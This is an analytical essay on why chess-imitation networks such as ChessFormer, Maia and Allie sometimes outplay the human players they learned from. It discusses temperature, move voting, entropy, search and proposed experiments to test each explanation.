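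These ratings are less precise than they look, and in one place the paper puts the first model at about 1450. A player rated 1500 should score about 43 points out of 100 against level 1, 12 against level 3 and only 2 against level 5, so most of the information comes from games against the weakest opponent. By a rough calculation, 300 games like these give a 95% interval of about 55 points either way, not counting the uncertainty in Stockfish's own ratings. The first two models' leads are much larger than that, but the third model's result could reflect either a small gain or a small loss.

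The models also generated moves one character at a time, and choosing the most common character at each step can give a different move from choosing the most common move. Suppose the demonstrators play e4 40% of the time, Nf3 35% and Nc3 25%. The most common move is e4, but 60% of the moves start with N, so a model at temperature 0 chooses N first and then plays Nf3.

Illegal moves could exaggerate the effect of temperature. If 10% of a model's attempts at temperature 1 were illegal, it would almost never make the five illegal attempts in a row that forfeit a game. But if 40% were illegal, it would forfeit about a third of its games, and lowering the temperature could raise its rating without improving its choice among legal moves. A temperature sweep should therefore count forfeits separately.

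### What changes in single positions

Zhang and colleagues also examined where the gain came from. They took 100 games that the first model had played at temperature 0.001 against Stockfish level 1. In each position they sampled 100 alternative moves at temperature 1 and used Stockfish to estimate the model's chance of winning after each move. They also checked how often the model's move was among Stockfish's top choices.

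| Temperature | Average chance of winning | Best move | Among the top three | Among the top five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8% | 22.6% | 44.0% | 56.3% |
| 0.75 | 38.8% | 25.1% | 47.8% | 60.4% |
| 0.001 | 39.95% | 29.6% | 54.3% | 66.9% |

The lowest temperature raised the chance of winning by 2.15 percentage points on average, and by more than 5 in some positions. The researchers conclude that large improvements in a few positions matter more than small ones in many. In one of their examples, Black loses a lot of material unless a rook moves to one particular square. At temperature 1 the model sometimes plays something else, but as the temperature falls it settles on the right move. This matches how weak players often lose, by playing reasonably for a while and then blundering.

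The gains can't simply be added up over a game. With about 38 moves per game, they would total 82 points, which is impossible for a model that wins less than half the time. Stockfish's estimates suit strong play from both sides, but here both sides soon lose much of what they gain.

The comparison is also between the model at a low temperature and the same model at a higher one. It shows that lowering the temperature improves the model's moves. Showing that the model chooses better moves than the demonstrators would require measuring their moves in the same way.

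### Why the third model did not beat its cap

Zhang and colleagues suggest that the third model's demonstrators were not diverse enough. On their account, someone rated 1000 plays like someone rated 1500 with random errors added, but the same is not true of players rated 1500 and 2000. To measure diversity, they calculated the normalized entropy of the moves people chose in a position $x$ with $m$ legal moves:

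$$\frac{-\sum_y \bar f(y \mid x)\,\log_2 \bar f(y \mid x)}{\log_2 m}$$

The normalized entropy of the moves played in a position is 0 if everyone plays the same move and 1 if all legal moves are equally common. The averages come from a million games sampled from each dataset, using only positions with more than 100 recorded moves, which left about 2,700 to 3,200 positions per dataset. Average entropy was lower for the dataset capped at a 1300 rating than for the one capped at 1000, and lowest for the one capped at 1500.

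The trend fits their explanation, but entropy measures how much players disagree, not whether their errors cancel. Suppose a position has 30 legal moves, and 60% of players find the best one while 40% make the same blunder. The vote picks the best move, and the normalized entropy is 0.20. If the percentages are swapped, the vote picks the blunder, but the entropy is the same.

Positions that occur more than 100 times are also mostly openings, where several moves may be equally good and players choose by taste. Entropy can fall just because better players blunder less. A vote then has fewer errors to correct, but the remaining errors may cancel as well as before.

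Alternatively, the model itself may be the limit. If all three models end up near 1500 regardless of their demonstrators' strength, that may be the best this network can play after this much training. The third model would then fail to beat its cap even if its demonstrators' errors cancelled perfectly.

The two explanations overlap because the network has to construct most of the votes itself. After about move 15, nearly every position is new, so the data contain only one player's choice for it. The network can pool several players' choices only if it recognises that different positions call for similar moves. Zhang and colleagues show that its internal representations group positions by who is winning, which is some evidence that it recognises such similarities. A network that was worse at this would produce a worse vote, even if it were trained on the same players.

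### Maia and the committee explanation

Zhang and colleagues say in their blog post that their main inspiration was Maia 1, an earlier model that learned from players rated 1100 to 1200 but consistently played at about 1500. It is one of nine models from McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg's team, each trained on 12 million Lichess games between players in a single 100-point rating band. Each model takes the board position as input and plays the move to which it assigns the highest probability, without searching ahead, so it is a cleaner test of voting than a model that writes one character at a time.

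Lichess keeps a separate rating for each speed of game, from bullet (about a minute per player) through blitz and rapid to classical. These are ratings of three Maias from May and June 2024:

| Demonstrators' band | Bullet | Blitz | Rapid | Classical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1100–1199 | 1520 | 1459 | 1530 | 1578 |
| 1500–1599 | 1686 | 1498 | 1662 | – |
| 1900–1999 | – | 1644 | 1782 | – |

The weakest Maia is rated far above its band at every speed. Its Lichess rating was 1459 in blitz, at least 260 points above any player it imitated, and 1530 in rapid. The result for the middle Maia is less clear. It was rated 1498 in blitz, no better than its demonstrators, but 1662 in rapid. The strongest Maia is well below its band in both formats. It was rated 1644 in blitz, and by April 2026 its rating was 1686, still more than 200 points below the band.

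The demonstrators' ratings rise by 800 points from the weakest band to the strongest, while the models' ratings rise by only 185 in blitz and 252 in rapid. If ratings change linearly between neighbouring Maias, a model would match its demonstrators at a rating of about 1500 in blitz and 1700 in rapid. The third ChessFormer's failure near 1500 fits this pattern.

Anderson, McIlroy and colleagues write in *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine* that every Maia plays above the level of its training games. They compare playing Maia 1100 to playing a committee of 1100-rated players, whose individual mistakes average out. The ratings support the claim that a Maia outplays its training games for the weakest model, but contradict it as a claim about every Maia.

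*Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu et al., 2021) reached the same conclusion from the bots' ratings. It found that the strongest Maia played clearly below its demonstrators except in bullet games, where people have little time to plan.

The clock may explain part of a bot's lead. People sometimes lose good positions because they run out of time, while a network can move almost instantly. Lichess lists a rapid game that the strongest Maia won this way. Such a win counts the same toward a rating as any other, even though the model's moves may have been no better than its opponent's.

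Many blunders are also not unique to one player. CSSLab, the Toronto research group that hosts the project, reports that even when a human makes a terrible mistake, such as leaving a queen undefended, Maia predicts that exact mistake more than 25% of the time. Maia plays the move it predicts, so it would have made the same blunder in those positions. A committee can therefore remove some of these errors but not all.

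CSSLab also points out that if players differed only in how often they blundered at random, no level would have a recognisable style of play. This counts against the idea that a 1000-rated player is a noisy 1500-rated one, because evenly spread noise would leave the most common move unchanged. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg found that the Maia model for 1100-rated players chose the same move as the 1300 model in 79% of positions, the 1500 model in 74% and the 1900 model in 65%. Near-ties between moves could account for some of the disagreement, but it grows steadily with the rating gap, which suggests that typical choices change as players improve.

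### Imitators of strong players

A lack of diversity could explain why an imitator fails to outperform its demonstrators, but it's harder to see how it could make the imitator worse than them. Evidence from the model Allie suggests that imitators of strong players have another problem.

Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2024), in *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, trained Allie on 91 million Lichess blitz games, with roughly equal numbers at each skill level. It has 355 million parameters and receives both players' ratings as part of its input, so a user can ask it to imitate a particular level. The researchers then had several versions, along with the Maias, play 7,483 games against people on Lichess. The table shows each system's estimated rating against weak and strong opponents:

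| System | Against 1100-rated players | Against 2500-rated players |
|---|---|---|
| Allie at temperature 1, imitating the opponent's level | 1134 | 2136 |
| Maia closest to the opponent's level | 1251 | 2138 |
| Allie's most likely move, imitating a 2500-rated player | 1799 | 2260 |
| Allie imitating the opponent's level, with search | 1196 | 2528 |

At the 1100 level, Allie at temperature 1 plays about as well as its demonstrators, as a perfect imitator would. At the 2500 level, it is more than 350 points worse than they are. Temperature 1 doesn't favour common moves, so voting can't be responsible for this gap. The model is failing to copy something that strong players do. Choosing the most likely move raises its rating to 2260, which is still 240 points below 2500.

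The missing ability is probably planning. The last version looks ahead by trying out sequences of moves, and searches more where a person would think longer. It judges positions with a network trained only on human games, and plays at about 2500. Jacob and colleagues found that a similar search also made the Maias better at predicting human moves. The improvement was largest for strong players, with a gain of 1.1 percentage points at the 1900 level and 0.2 at the 1100 level. They report a similar shortfall in Go, where imitators trained on games between top players had reached only a middling expert level.

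A larger network may not close the gap by itself. Doubling Allie's size raised its accuracy at predicting human moves by only 0.3 percentage points, while halving the training data lowered it by 1.0 point. But these figures measure prediction, and a small improvement in a few critical positions could have a larger effect on game results.

Networks that don't search can play far above 1500. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) describes a 191-million-parameter network trained on games that a strong chess program had played against itself. (Despite the name, its architecture is unrelated to Zhang and colleagues' ChessFormers.) The network had an estimated rating of 2374 when it chose moves without search. The rating scale differs from Lichess's, but the result shows that a limit near 1500 would be specific to the ChessFormers and their training.

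The same paper introduces Maia-3, which predicts human moves with 57.1% accuracy, compared with 52.0% for Maia-2. The paper doesn't report Maia-3's playing strength. If the older Maias played worse than the strong players they imitated because the imitation was inaccurate, Maia-3 should come closer to those players' strength.

### An ordinary ensemble effect

Some critics say "transcendence" is a grand name for an ordinary ensemble effect, in which a group's combined judgement is better than its members' individual judgements. They also say the benefit disappears among the strongest players, where it would matter most.

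Programmable Mutter's *When AIs outperform the experts that train them, is that AGI?* gives a more favourable reading, treating such a model as a way of extracting knowledge from a group rather than an intelligence of its own. It adds that the gain depends on mediocre players' errors not being highly correlated. The ChessFormer experiment did not test training on strong players, since its highest rating cap was 1500, slightly below the site's average. It therefore can't support the essay's claim that the model showed no gain when trained on really good players. Maia and Allie provide better evidence that the benefit fades as the players get stronger.

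Zhang and colleagues largely agree with the critics about the mechanism. They state that their results show only a model removing its demonstrators' errors, and offer no evidence that a model can find solutions beyond a human expert. A model that beats every demonstrator this way still meets the definition.

Their reading-comprehension test and their simulation don't settle how often this happens in practice, since neither compared a model with real demonstrators.

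### A better test

The ChessFormer design caps the ratings of the players used for training, which limits how good the best demonstrator can be without anyone having to identify that player. But ratings are estimates, and in a large group some players will be much better than their rating. If 100,000 players sit just below the cap and their ratings have a typical error of 50 points, about three of them will be underrated by more than 200. So a model with a lead of 200 points over the cap may not beat every player in the group, though a lead of 500 is large enough to avoid this problem.

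One way to check that players' skill is really below the rating cap is to use only players with long, stable records. In *Learning Models of Individual Behavior in Chess*, McIlroy-Young, Wang and colleagues (2022) selected players whose ratings varied little and whose accounts were more than a year old. The same rules would exclude most strong players on new accounts and people whose ratings had briefly dipped below the cap.

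The model and the demonstrators should then play under the same conditions, because a rating can depend heavily on the opponents. The 2138 in the Allie study belongs to the Maia for 1900-rated players, since that is the version closest to a 2500-rated opponent, but Lichess rated the same model below 1700 in blitz. Strong players may not try as hard against a bot, and lopsided results give imprecise ratings. The ChessFormer ratings are also hard to compare, because the people played other people while the models played Stockfish.

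A direct match between the model and players just below the cap would avoid this. If the two sides are close in strength, about 190 games would measure the difference to within 50 rating points, and about 740 to within 25. The time limit should be long enough that nobody loses on time.

Comparing individual moves would also help. Researchers could take positions from games left out of training and use a strong chess program to score the person's move, the model's move at temperature 1 and the model's most likely move. This would remove the effects of the clock and the opponent, and supply the human benchmark that the analysis of single positions lacked. A full match would still be necessary because errors can compound over a game.

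The temperature sweep should apply to whole legal moves and include temperature 1. If the model beats its demonstrators only at lower temperatures, the likely cause is the vote among their moves. If it beats them at temperature 1, the demonstrators may mostly play positions they understand well, or the model may not copy some of their errors.

### Many players or one

A temperature sweep can't tell whether a vote combines different players or just removes each player's random slips. Comparing a crowd with a single player could. Suppose every player finds the right move 70% of the time, and a perfect imitator always plays the most common move in its data:

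| Source of the errors | Imitator of one player | Imitator of many players |
|---|---|---|
| Random slips | 100% | 100% |
| Personal habits, different for each player | 70% | 100% |
| Mistakes that everyone shares | 70% | 70% |

At temperature 1, both imitators would score 70% in every row. At low temperatures, the gain of the model trained on one player shows how much removing slips helps, and any further gain by the model trained on the crowd comes from combining players.

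Real players probably make both personal and shared errors. McIlroy-Young and colleagues could identify individual players from their mistakes alone, which suggests that some mistakes are personal habits. Maia's success at predicting blunders suggests that others are widely shared.

The two models need equal amounts of data. Hundreds of Lichess players have at least 20,000 games each, so one model could learn from 20,000 games by a single player and the other from one game by each of 20,000 players with the same rating. Intermediate versions, such as 200 players with 100 games each, would show how the gain grows with the number of players. Researchers should repeat the one-player version with several different players, since any one of them may be unusual.

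Training is the main difficulty. Each Maia learned from 600 times as many games. McIlroy-Young and colleagues started their models of single players from a Maia, and found that models started from random weights did much worse. *Learning to Imitate with Less* (2025) reports that this method needed about 5,000 games per player to improve on the ordinary Maia. *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors* (2026) also starts from a model of many players, Maia-2, and improves its accuracy by only 0.5%.

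Starting from a crowd's model would spoil this comparison, because the one-player model would inherit the crowd's vote. A network trained on random legal games might be a better starting point, because it would have learned the rules but no human preferences. Both models might still play badly, but the comparison would be fair as long as they started from the same network and had the same amount of training.

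### What would count against each explanation

Each explanation predicts something that the others don't:

| Explanation | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|
| Low temperature takes a vote that removes errors | The model's lead is just as large at temperature 1 |
| The vote combines different players | A model of one player gains as much as a model of many |
| The third ChessFormer's data lacked useful diversity | Voting improves the moves of players capped at 1500 as much as those of players capped at 1000 |
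| The network itself limits all three ChessFormers to about 1500 | The same network, trained in the same way on 2000-rated players, plays well above 1500 |
| Strong players plan in ways that a network without search cannot copy | A better imitator without search matches them |
| The lead comes from the clock or the rating method | The model still chooses better moves than its demonstrators in the same positions |

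Researchers can test the diversity explanation without training a model. For each position with more than 100 recorded moves, they could find the most common move in one half of the records, then use a strong chess program to compare its quality with the average quality of the moves in the other half. This directly measures whether voting improves play, which entropy does not. Repeating the test for each rating cap would show whether the benefit shrinks as players get better.

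The recorded positions are still mostly openings. To test the middle of the game, researchers could show the same 200 positions to 50 players at each level and score the most common move in each. If choosing the most common move helped 1500-rated players as much as 1000-rated ones, the third ChessFormer probably failed because of its network or training.
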